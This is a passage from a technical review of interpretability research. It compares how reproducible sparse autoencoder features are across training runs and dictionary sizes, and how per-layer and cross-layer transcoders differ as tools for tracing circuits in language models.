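*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strict matches rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a second run would find the same features.

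Ghosh and colleagues also prove that matching should become complete as data grows, provided that both runs have the same objective, the loss on the data reflects the true average loss, training reaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of its features. By the same reasoning, if two seeds produce different dictionaries despite plenty of data, either training missed the best solution or the objective has several. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, which better training might avoid, but better training would not help if the best solution isn't unique.

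### Larger dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary contains the same features as a smaller one, divided more finely. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

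Features tended to improve reconstruction if their highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, so Leask and colleagues called such features novel. They used a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma, so its results are not directly comparable with GPT-2's. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of around 0.3 with its nearest counterpart. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. In a graph made with the smaller dictionary, "make sure" would be part of an error node.

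The remaining features mostly represented the same information as the smaller dictionary's features. Some split one of those features, but others resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six features and activates two for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one, which the sparsity penalty favours.

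To see whether real features are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE on the writing directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and represented each direction with about four of them. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts resembled features from ordinary SAEs of similar size.

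The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the writing directions, so it leaves much of each feature unexplained. It also doesn't show what activates a feature. An Einstein feature might write a sum of science, fame and Germany but activate only on text about Einstein, and separate features for those three concepts would not reproduce that condition. A graph with one Einstein node can therefore imply a different trigger for the next step than a graph with three separate nodes.

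Agreement between widths can be much higher for simple features. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) studied a small transformer trained on chemical structures written as text. Between SAEs with 2,048 and 8,192 features, the average best-match cosine similarity was above 0.92 in the early layers, but recovery was lower in deeper layers.

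### Stable and unstable features

An overall share doesn't tell a researcher whether a particular node would survive retraining. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. The data and their order were identical, and only the starting weights differed. For feature $i$ in one SAE, they counted how many of the other $N = 95$ contained a feature with a similar writing direction:

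$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(v_i,\, v_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the feature's writing direction, $v_j^{(k)}$ is the writing direction of feature $j$ in SAE $k$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable, and the average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact shares are uncertain. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the reading directions.

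The unstable features mattered less on average. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The researchers compensated for this difference by switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but reconstruction and next-word prediction still worsened much less than when they switched off the stable ones.

Unstable and stable features also differed in content. Automatically written descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and "phrase" for 4% and 32%. A typical unstable feature responds to "wr" at the start of a word, and a typical stable one to "no longer". Unstable features hardly matter for ordinary text, but they may matter more in circuits about spelling. The acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues, for example, depends on the first letters of words, so unstable features could be central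 to that task if spelling features are also unstable in the dictionary it uses.

In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell with depth, from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, it was never above about 4% in the layers tested. The pattern was less regular in Pythia-160M, where the share reached 47% in a layer 7 dictionary with 65,536 features. More training on GPT-2 lowered the share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

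### Subspaces that recur

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the region they occupy did. In sets of equal size, the writing directions of unstable features effectively used 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, while those of stable features used 80–81%. The main directions of the unstable set in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable sets in others.

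Some overlap would occur by chance in a region of about 450 to 500 dimensions, because a random direction has about 59% of its squared length inside any 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space. Better evidence comes from a classifier that predicts whether a feature is unstable from its writing direction alone. Trained on one SAE, it worked almost as well on another (F1 about 0.73), so the unstable features tend to lie in similar places each time.

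The proposed explanation is that the SAEs find the same subspace but divide it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy model to see whether this could happen. It has 100 true features in 32 dimensions, and each data point is the sum of eight of them. Eighty of the features point in general directions, and the other twenty lie in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The features they learned for the other twenty reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces these features spanned were more alike than expected by chance.

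Different choices of direction within the plane can't fully explain the instability, even in the toy model. With four evenly spaced directions, every other direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them, close enough to count as a match. The learned features presumably also contain parts of directions outside the plane. The researchers partly recovered the twenty true directions by taking data points with just one active unstable feature, adding back the SAE's error and clustering the results, but they had to know how many directions to look for. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

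### Edges between unstable features

If two dictionaries divide a subspace differently, they also divide its influence differently. Suppose an early layer writes the vector (1, 1) and a later layer reads both coordinates. In both layers, dictionary C has features along the two axes, and dictionary D has the same features turned by 45 degrees. Both of C's features are then active in each layer, while D has only one active feature per layer, along (0.71, 0.71), because its feature along (−0.71, 0.71) is off.

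| Dictionary | Source writes | Activation | Target reads | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| D | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |

Dictionary C's graph has two separate pathways and dictionary D's has one, although both describe the same vector passing between the same two layers. An edge between two unstable features may be an arbitrary part of a real influence between two subspaces, so the number of pathways and the strength of each may not be properties of the model.

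The features in this example would even count as matches, since (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have a cosine of 0.71. In three dimensions, the direction midway between the axes has a cosine of only 0.58 with each axis, so a similar rotation could produce features that don't match at all.

C and D agree on the whole vector. A researcher could draw one node for the subspace and calculate its combined effect on each later feature, or on a later subspace. The resulting circuit would depend less on the seed, but it would be less detailed and would hide any real distinctions within the subspace. In the toy model, for example, the twenty directions in the plane are real, but the SAEs fail to find them.

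### A function that seems to outlast its features

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, claim that a causal property can be stable even when the features are not. They studied small networks trained to solve differential equations over space and time. For each of six equations, they trained three networks from different seeds, then trained three SAEs with 512 features each on every network. SAEs trained on the same network had few features in common. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.353, and only 1.5% of features exceeded 0.7.

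For each physical quantity, such as the gradient of the solution, they picked the feature whose activation correlated best with it. They removed that feature's contribution from the original network and measured what fraction of the space-time domain contained 80% of the resulting change. The fraction averaged 32%, compared with 59% for principal components. They conclude that this localisation is a property of the network and doesn't depend on a particular SAE.

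Their experiment doesn't test this, because they never repeated the interventions with a network's second or third SAE. They compared features across three SAEs of the same network, but compared localisation across three different networks. They also report that localisation varied by less than 0.05 between networks for four of the six equations, but the table they cite gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33.

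The measure itself is another problem. The network's output is a linear function of the layer they studied, so removing feature $k$ changes the output by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\; W_{\text{out}}\,d_k$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation at place $x$ and time $t$, $d_k$ is the direction it writes, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output layer. Only $z_k$ varies over the domain. The change is therefore localised exactly where the feature's activation is, and any sparse feature will score well. By the paper's own definition, features matched for average activation were in fact more localised than the chosen ones for four of the six equations, although the text counts this as a success. It remains possible that different dictionaries supply different features with the same causal role, but this study is little evidence for it.

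### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of dictionaries to check one takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 features, 64 of them active per token. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features with a match in only one, which makes the prediction task easier.

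The predictor uses six measurements, including how often a feature is active, how strongly, and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. It reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that a randomly chosen stable feature got a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time. Activation frequency alone reached 0.610. The best single measurement was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's writing direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, which reached 0.816.

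Crowded features were more stable, which surprised the researchers, who had expected crowded regions to leave more freedom to choose different directions. Accidental matches could explain this, since a crowded region offers more chances for them, but matched features were active on the same tokens (median correlation 0.90), while a feature and its second-best match were not (at most 0.03). This supports the matches among stable features but doesn't show whether the unstable ones divide up a shared subspace.

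A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the measurements for that model, but did worse than chance without rescaling. A researcher with only one dictionary could use such a predictor to flag doubtful nodes in a graph, though nobody has shown that this works for transcoders.

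### Training more stable dictionaries

The dictionary's design makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 features. HierarchicalTopK is a version of TopK in which one dictionary must reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty on activations | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
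| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

At similar sparsity, the more stable designs reconstruct less accurately, but the amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in stability varies. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features and a TopK SAE with 80 both explained 0.902 of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU SAE's features were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK SAE's.

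Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary by pooling the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that had reappeared most often and training the result briefly. It reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. On standard benchmarks, its single features were slightly better at identifying a concept, but switching features off was slightly less effective at removing one. Some of the selected features became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions are of some use.

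Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the training of a single SAE. In an ordinary SAE, the directions that a feature reads and writes can drift apart. Their method forces the two to satisfy

$$w_{\text{enc},i} \cdot w_{\text{dec},i} = 1$$

for every feature $i$. A feature that writes one unit along its own direction then reads back exactly one unit. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 features, dictionaries trained in this way from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training, though the paper shows this only as a curve. The idea does not carry over directly to transcoders, which read an MLP's input and write its output, so there is no reason for the two directions to agree.

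Features can also appear stable across runs for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Brzozowski and Chung report that a rival method, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable because all its runs shared a starting point. A bias in the objective can have the same effect. In the New York example, the sparsity penalty is lower for the dictionary with the misleading combined feature. If training always reached the best solution, every seed would learn that feature, and it would appear perfectly stable. Retraining can therefore reveal features that depend on chance, but not errors that the objective causes in every run.

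### A retraining test for graphs

These studies all compare features, and none appears to have traced the same prompt with independently trained dictionaries and compared the resulting graphs. Lim and colleagues point out that their matched features respond to the same inputs but may not play the same causal role. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a benchmark, still under review, that tests matched features by removing or swapping them. This is closer to comparing circuits, but it still concerns single features.

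A direct test would begin with several sets of transcoders that have the same size and sparsity but different seeds. Some runs should also use a different data order, because Lim and colleagues suspect that sharing the order, as most of these experiments did, makes features easier to match. Researchers would then build a graph from every set for each prompt, using the same output and pruning rule.

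They would then match the nodes. Embeddings and logits are the same in every graph, so counting them would inflate the agreement. Two features should count as a match only if they are at the same layer and token, are active on similar text, and have similar reading and writing directions. Where no single feature matches, a group of features might. A group matches if the sum of what its members write, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, agrees with the corresponding sum in the other dictionary. The researchers have to fix the groups before looking at the edges, or they could choose groups that make the graphs agree. The groups must also leave out the error nodes, because the corrections in a local replacement model force each layer's total to agree across dictionaries.

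Edges can then be compared as shares of each target's input. If $w_e$ and $w'_e$ are the shares for edge $e$ in the two graphs, one possible score is

$$\frac{\sum_e \min(|w_e|, |w'_e|)}{\sum_e \max(|w_e|, |w'_e|)}$$

where an edge that is missing from one graph, or has the opposite sign there, adds nothing to the top. Suppose one graph gives the Austin feature 60% of its input from Texas. The other gives it 40% from Texas and 20% from a feature for southern states that has no match. The score is $0.4 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5$, although both graphs contain the path from Texas to Austin.

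The score should be compared with two baselines. Shuffling the matches within each layer would show how much agreement arises by chance, and comparing a dictionary with a copy trained slightly longer would show how much agreement to expect when hardly anything has changed.

The last step is to intervene in the original model. As the New York example showed, each graph can pass a test along directions from its own dictionary. A fairer test would suppress a feature from one dictionary and use the other dictionary's graph to predict the effect. If the predictions hold whichever dictionary the feature comes from, the graphs describe the same mechanism, even where their nodes differ. If each graph correctly predicts only the effects of suppressing its own dictionary's features, the pathway depends on the seed.

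## The same behaviour traced with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Two teams have traced the same prompts with both per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can also write to later layers. If an intermediate step appears in only one of the resulting graphs, the two graphs imply different things about what would happen if that step failed.

### Shorter paths

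For Ameisen and colleagues, one of the main advantages of CLTs is that they shorten the paths in a graph. The researchers weight each path from the prompt to the output by its strength. In the Dallas graph worked by hand earlier, the path with two edges has a strength of 0.2 and the path with three has a strength of 0.36, so the average path length is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.36}{0.2 + 0.36} \approx 2.6$$

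For the 18-layer research model, they report an average of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, each with 10 million features in total. So there are on average 1.3 features between a word of the prompt and the prediction with the CLT, and 2.7 with the PLTs. (They list these figures next to graphs of a single prompt, and it is unclear whether the averages cover others.)

That prompt is "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The PLT graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, the Copenhagen features are all in layer 1 and write directly to the later layers.

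The chain probably reflects repeated writing by the model itself. In GPT-2 and several other models, including this one, the residual stream vector grows in length from layer to layer, and each layer divides the stream by its size before reading it. A contribution of fixed size therefore makes up a shrinking share of what later layers read. If the stream doubles in length over four layers, that share halves. To keep the information from fading, the model has to write it again. PLTs need a new feature for each rewrite, while a CLT can represent them all with one. Shi and colleagues cite a related result on an 18-layer model, in which a single dictionary shared by all layers reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features.

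Merging the chain also makes tracing more reliable. If one PLT in the middle of the model lacks a Copenhagen feature, the path back to the prompt breaks at that layer. With a CLT, the path depends on fewer features.

### What the merged chain hides

The same prompt also shows a drawback of the CLT. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other in a chain. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model itself works through such a chain, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

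A transformer's layers run in only one direction, so the chain is not strictly a loop. A Copenhagen feature raises a Denmark feature in a later layer, which raises another Copenhagen feature in a layer after that. A CLT feature can't be part of such a chain, because it reads the residual stream only in its own layer, and its activation there fixes what it writes to every later layer. For example, a Denmark feature in layer 6 can't raise a Copenhagen feature in layer 1.

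Suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers would test this difference. If the reinforcement is real, this should weaken the information about Copenhagen that later layers add, whereas the CLT graph predicts no such effect.

The replacement score can't distinguish merging copies of one feature from skipping a real step, because both shorten paths and the score favours short paths.

### Where the activity is

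Lange and colleagues, who had found a CLT skipping a layer in their XOR model, looked for signs of the same behaviour in two language models. They argued that extra decoders add little to the sparsity penalty, so a CLT should use early features as much as possible.

A cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders were trained on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text. Both had 10,000 features per layer, with an average of 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few.

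The per-layer transcoders (PLTs) served as a control, since some layers might need more features than others. PLTs are usually trained separately, but the researchers trained them together on one summed loss, which allowed training to distribute their active features unevenly across layers. The number of active features still stayed about the same from layer to layer, so the uneven distribution in the cross-layer transcoder seems to come from its cross-layer design.

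The second comparison used Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, the researchers built a graph with each kind of transcoder, collected all the positive edges, and calculated what share of their total weight came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\ \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\ \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of edges that start from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. With PLTs, $C(n)$ rose roughly in a straight line, so every layer contributed a similar amount. With the CLT, nearly all of the weight came from layers 0 and 1. The write-up describes 60 prompts, split equally among memorised passages, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet, but the figure caption gives 45.

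The Gemma comparison is less well controlled than the GPT-2 one because different groups trained the two dictionaries. The PLTs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Lieberum and colleagues, and use JumpReLU. The CLT comes from Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, uses plain ReLU and has about 98,000 features per layer. Differences in size, activation function or training data could explain part of the contrast. Training a matched pair would take a manageable amount of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for this model on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU.

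Even a matched pair of transcoders would not resolve the main ambiguity. If information about Copenhagen is available from layer 1 and later layers only keep it readable, a CLT that works as intended will attribute all of it to layer 1. So the profiles show that a CLT moves activity towards the early layers, but not whether it skips any steps.

CLTs can also have important features in later layers. In Goodfire's GPT-2 graph for the prompt about 1711, the features were densest in the later layers, and the strongest input to the answer "18" came from layer 8 of 12. This graph covers only one prompt, and Goodfire ranked features by their direct edges to the output, so the result is consistent with the first layer having many active features.

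### A memorised licence

The most detailed comparison concerns the MIT licence, a short standard text that accompanies much free software. It permits people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with almost 100% probability, and Lange and colleagues asked whether this prediction comes from memorisation alone or also from general knowledge of language.

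In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer features are active on the word "or". One promotes every form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs in general, from "edit" to "bake", so together the two groups promote "sell" over its other forms and over other present-tense verbs.

The verb-form features get their input directly from the verbs in the list and from some features for software or legal text. The "sell" features get theirs from a larger circuit, one part of which recognises the "and/or" construction while another recognises the context of a software licence. Words specific to the licence also have direct edges to the "sell" features, and these edges may reflect memorisation. On this reading, Gemma's general circuits are always active, and a few memorised connections correct their prediction to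 match the text.

The CLT graph also has an important "sell" feature, along with one active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But both get most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single words or are active on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-form features. This graph suggests that Gemma looks the passage up and hardly uses general grammar.

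If the PLT account is right, Gemma should still favour a verb of the right form when the wording of the licence changes. A small change could break the prediction if Gemma is only recalling the passage from memory.

To test whether the verb-form features are as general as they look, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. They therefore respond to such lists outside the licence too, but since they did not activate as expected in the other nine, "lists of present-tense verbs" is probably too broad a label.

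The researchers also steered Gemma by reversing the features, with a strength of −0.7 times their activation. It then predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same features were active in a licence the researchers had made up, and steering them shifted the prediction from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

The CLT graph would have given a reader no reason to expect this. But the steered features are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is Gemma's last. With so few layers remaining, reversing a feature that promotes present-tense verbs will almost automatically lower the scores of those verbs. The experiment shows that Gemma's late layers have a direction for verb form, but it provides little evidence about whether the PLT graph correctly describes the computation leading up to it.

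Lange and colleagues argue that a CLT could reasonably fold the verb-form step into a feature for the licence if that step occurred only in the licence. Since the step also occurs elsewhere, they think leaving it out removes a real intermediate computation. They concede that the CLT's account could be right, because Gemma may use a shallow lookup here and the intermediate steps may be an artifact of the PLTs. PLTs are not a reliable standard either, since in Olah's absolute-value example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a single-layer transcoder used a different method from the network it imitated.

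A commenter on the write-up raised a less interesting explanation, that this particular CLT may simply have missed a feature. Lange replied that this was not a one-off error, because the loss function encourages CLTs to miss such features, and that the team was working on more cases. He also said that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which ought to be the simplest, and that the team couldn't explain why. That is a reason for caution about the CLT's account of this passage in particular.

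### One feature kept up, or several steps

To tell whether a CLT has merged copies or skipped a step, researchers need to know how the model's layers depend on each other. Lange and colleagues distinguish two cases. In *cross-layer superposition*, several layers act like one large MLP, each adding to the same feature without using the others' results. In a *multi-step circuit*, a later layer uses an earlier layer's result to compute something else.

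They propose an experiment called *inter-layer ablation*. Switching off a neuron is not enough, because that removes its contribution to everything that follows. The experiment instead hides one layer's result from a particular later layer and leaves it in the stream for the rest of the model. If $x$ is the stream before layer 1 and $u$ is what layer 1 writes, then, leaving out attention, the stream after layer 2 changes from

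$$x + u + \text{MLP}_2(x + u) \qquad \text{to} \qquad x + u + \text{MLP}_2(x)$$

Suppose layer 1 sees the word "Copenhagen" and writes one unit along a Copenhagen direction $c$. Layer 2 also writes one unit, either along $c$ or along a separate Denmark direction $d$. It may do so because it sees the word itself or because it sees what layer 1 wrote:

| What layer 2 does | Normal result | Result with $u$ hidden from layer 2 | If a CLT shows one step from the word |
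|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $c$ because of the word | $c = 2$ | $c = 2$ | Correct |
| Adds $c$ because of layer 1's $c$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 1$ | Merges an amplification |
| Adds $d$ because of layer 1's $c$ | $c = 1,\ d = 1$ | $c = 1,\ d = 0$ | Skips a step |
| Adds $d$ because of the word | $c = 1,\ d = 1$ | $c = 1,\ d = 1$ | Correct |

A single CLT feature that reads the word in layer 1 and writes to both layers reproduces the normal result in every row, so only the ablation shows which layers depend on which.

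Lange and colleagues expect behaviour to survive the ablation under cross-layer superposition and to break in a multi-step circuit. As the table shows, the ablation needs a second check because amplification also depends on the earlier layer, so the behaviour breaks even though both layers write the same feature. The chain of seven Copenhagen features is probably amplification, and merging it may do little harm.

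The second check compares the directions that two layers write. If they are nearly perpendicular, the later layer is not just repeating the earlier one. Lange and colleagues treat this as clear evidence of a multi-step circuit, but the last row is an exception, because layer 2 can compute something new without using layer 1's result. A step counts as skipped only if the direction changes and the later layer's result disappears when the earlier layer's output is hidden.

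This is easy to test in the XOR model, where every value has its own direction, but harder in a language model, where directions overlap. Hiding everything that a layer wrote also removes unrelated information that the next layer needs. Hiding only one feature requires knowing its direction, which usually comes from a dictionary, so the test could have the same problem it is meant to solve. The result may also be mixed, because models can use direct and indirect routes at once. In an August 2025 joint replication by Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 2B graph in which Dallas leads to Austin both through Texas and by shortcuts that bypass it.

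In the licence example, one could block the late layers from reading what the middle layers write at the word "or". If Gemma still predicted "sell" with near certainty, the middle-layer steps at that word would be unnecessary, as the CLT graph implies. If the probability of "sell" fell sharply, the middle layers must contribute something essential there, though not necessarily the steps in the PLT graph.

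### The case from CLT users

Researchers who use CLTs mostly defend them for other reasons. Draye and colleagues argue that copies of the same feature in many layers expand a graph to hundreds of nodes, and that CLTs make it compact enough to read.

The joint replication compared CLTs and PLTs with roughly the same number of parameters on GPT-2, which meant giving the PLTs four times as many features per layer. The CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at a given sparsity, though the PLTs were not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

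Lindsey and colleagues leave open why cross-layer connections help and what they correspond to in the model. One hypothesis is that an MLP partly acts as a linear map that carries earlier features forward. If so, a PLT with an added linear connection should do about as well as a CLT, but in GPT-2 it did not. Some of the CLTs' advantage might come from skipping steps in the model's computation, although the replication didn't test this.

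*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs in an image model with either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and found very similar classification accuracy. Both kinds did well when they replaced only late layers, and worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. The rest of the paper uses CLTs because they show contributions across layers, which are the disputed part of a CLT graph.

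Perturbation tests offer the CLT some support. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, then compared the effects. The effects agreed in direction about equally well for CLTs and PLTs. PLTs had the smaller error one layer later, but errors grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest PLTs. One might expect CLTs to do clearly worse if they often skipped important steps, but these results are averages, which a few skipped steps would hardly affect.

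Experiments on individual CLT features are harder to interpret. Lange and colleagues had hoped that CLTs would make steering easier, since each property should have only one feature, but steering was often less straightforward. Ameisen and colleagues explain one reason. A feature in layer 1 may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model, layer 2's output may cause layer 3's. Adding the feature's contribution at both layers then counts the effect twice. They usually avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs once and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer. But this also overwrites any knock-on effects within those layers, so it can't reveal a step that the CLT skipped there.

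Some CLT studies find structure in a model's middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on several languages form a shared space for them there. A CLT that moved everything into the first layers would not show this, but finding features in the middle layers doesn't establish that the edges between them are right.

Hanna and colleagues describe a more direct counterexample, a CLT graph for Gemma 2 2B with a genuine intermediate step. They used the CLT from Hanna and Piotrowski, as Lange and colleagues did, and report that the graph for the Dallas prompt contains Texas features. When Hanna and colleagues reversed and amplified these features and activated California features, the model's top prediction changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%).

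That graph may not have come from this CLT. The features highlighted in the linked graph all have numbers below 16,000, which would be very unlikely in a dictionary with about 98,000 features per layer. They also include six Texas features spread from layer 4 to layer 20, the sort of chain that a CLT is supposed to merge. The graph may come from a smaller dictionary, possibly a set of PLTs.

### Features with a shorter reach

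There are options between writing to one layer and writing to all of them. Like Lange and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues suggest limiting how many layers a feature can write to, though mainly to save computation. They also suggest allowing cross-layer connections only for features in certain layers, or for a random subset.

They did test a related design, the *incremental CLT*, whose features have an encoder in every layer. A feature's activation in a given layer is the sum of what its encoders have detected so far, so unlike an ordinary CLT feature, it can respond to something the model works out halfway through. A Copenhagen feature could become stronger after a Denmark feature had become active, and the graph could in principle represent this exchange between the two features, which an ordinary CLT does not show.

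In GPT-2, incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With an added linear connection, they performed about as well as ordinary CLTs. The comparison used replacement scores, so whether these features follow the model's intermediate steps more closely is still untested.

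## Learned features compared with the model's own neurons

A model's neurons are part of the model itself, so they stay the same however often researchers retrain the dictionary. If the same pathway appears among both learned features and neurons, it is unlikely to be an artifact of how the dictionary was trained. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and in early comparisons it took far more neurons than features to explain the same behaviour. Work from 2026 suggests that those comparisons underrated neurons, at least in the later layers.

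### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reused the subject-verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They ranked units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. The first test measured ablation faithfulness, which should be 1. The second replaced the circuit itself with average values and measured how much of the preference for the right verb remained, which should be 0.

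The result depended heavily on the definition of a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the individual numbers in the vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the numbers between the MLP's two matrices, which are neurons in the sense used so far. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each of these numbers separately, which is a reason to expect each one to represent something meaningful. That reason doesn't apply to the output numbers. Circuits of neurons between the matrices were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output numbers.

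That still left neurons somewhat less sparse than SAE features. The remaining gap closed when the researchers changed how they estimated each unit's effect. The method of Marks and colleagues takes the gradient at ten points between two prompts. *RelP* (relevance patching) takes it once, in a linearised version of the model:

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

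Here $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and $m$ is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. Like a local replacement model, the linearised version freezes the attention patterns and normalisation. It also freezes part of each MLP's nonlinearity. It is used only to pick the circuit, which is then tested on the original model.

Llama's MLPs are *gated*, which means that each neuron has two reading directions and multiplies the results:

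$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$$

RelP treats the sigmoid as a constant. Suppose the constant is 1 and the two products are 2 and 3, so the neuron's activation is 6. Multiplying each product by its gradient and adding the results gives $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each multiplication of this kind. Without the correction, a path's score would double every time it went through an MLP.

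With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. Neurons also did well when the researchers ranked them using only one prompt from each pair.

In this comparison, which didn't include transcoders, neurons matched one collection of SAEs on one grammatical task. The edges were also much harder to narrow down than the nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues kept about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for anyone to read. Both tests also replace activations with averages, which Geng and colleagues found can rank a worse circuit above a better one.

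### From Dallas to Austin in two models

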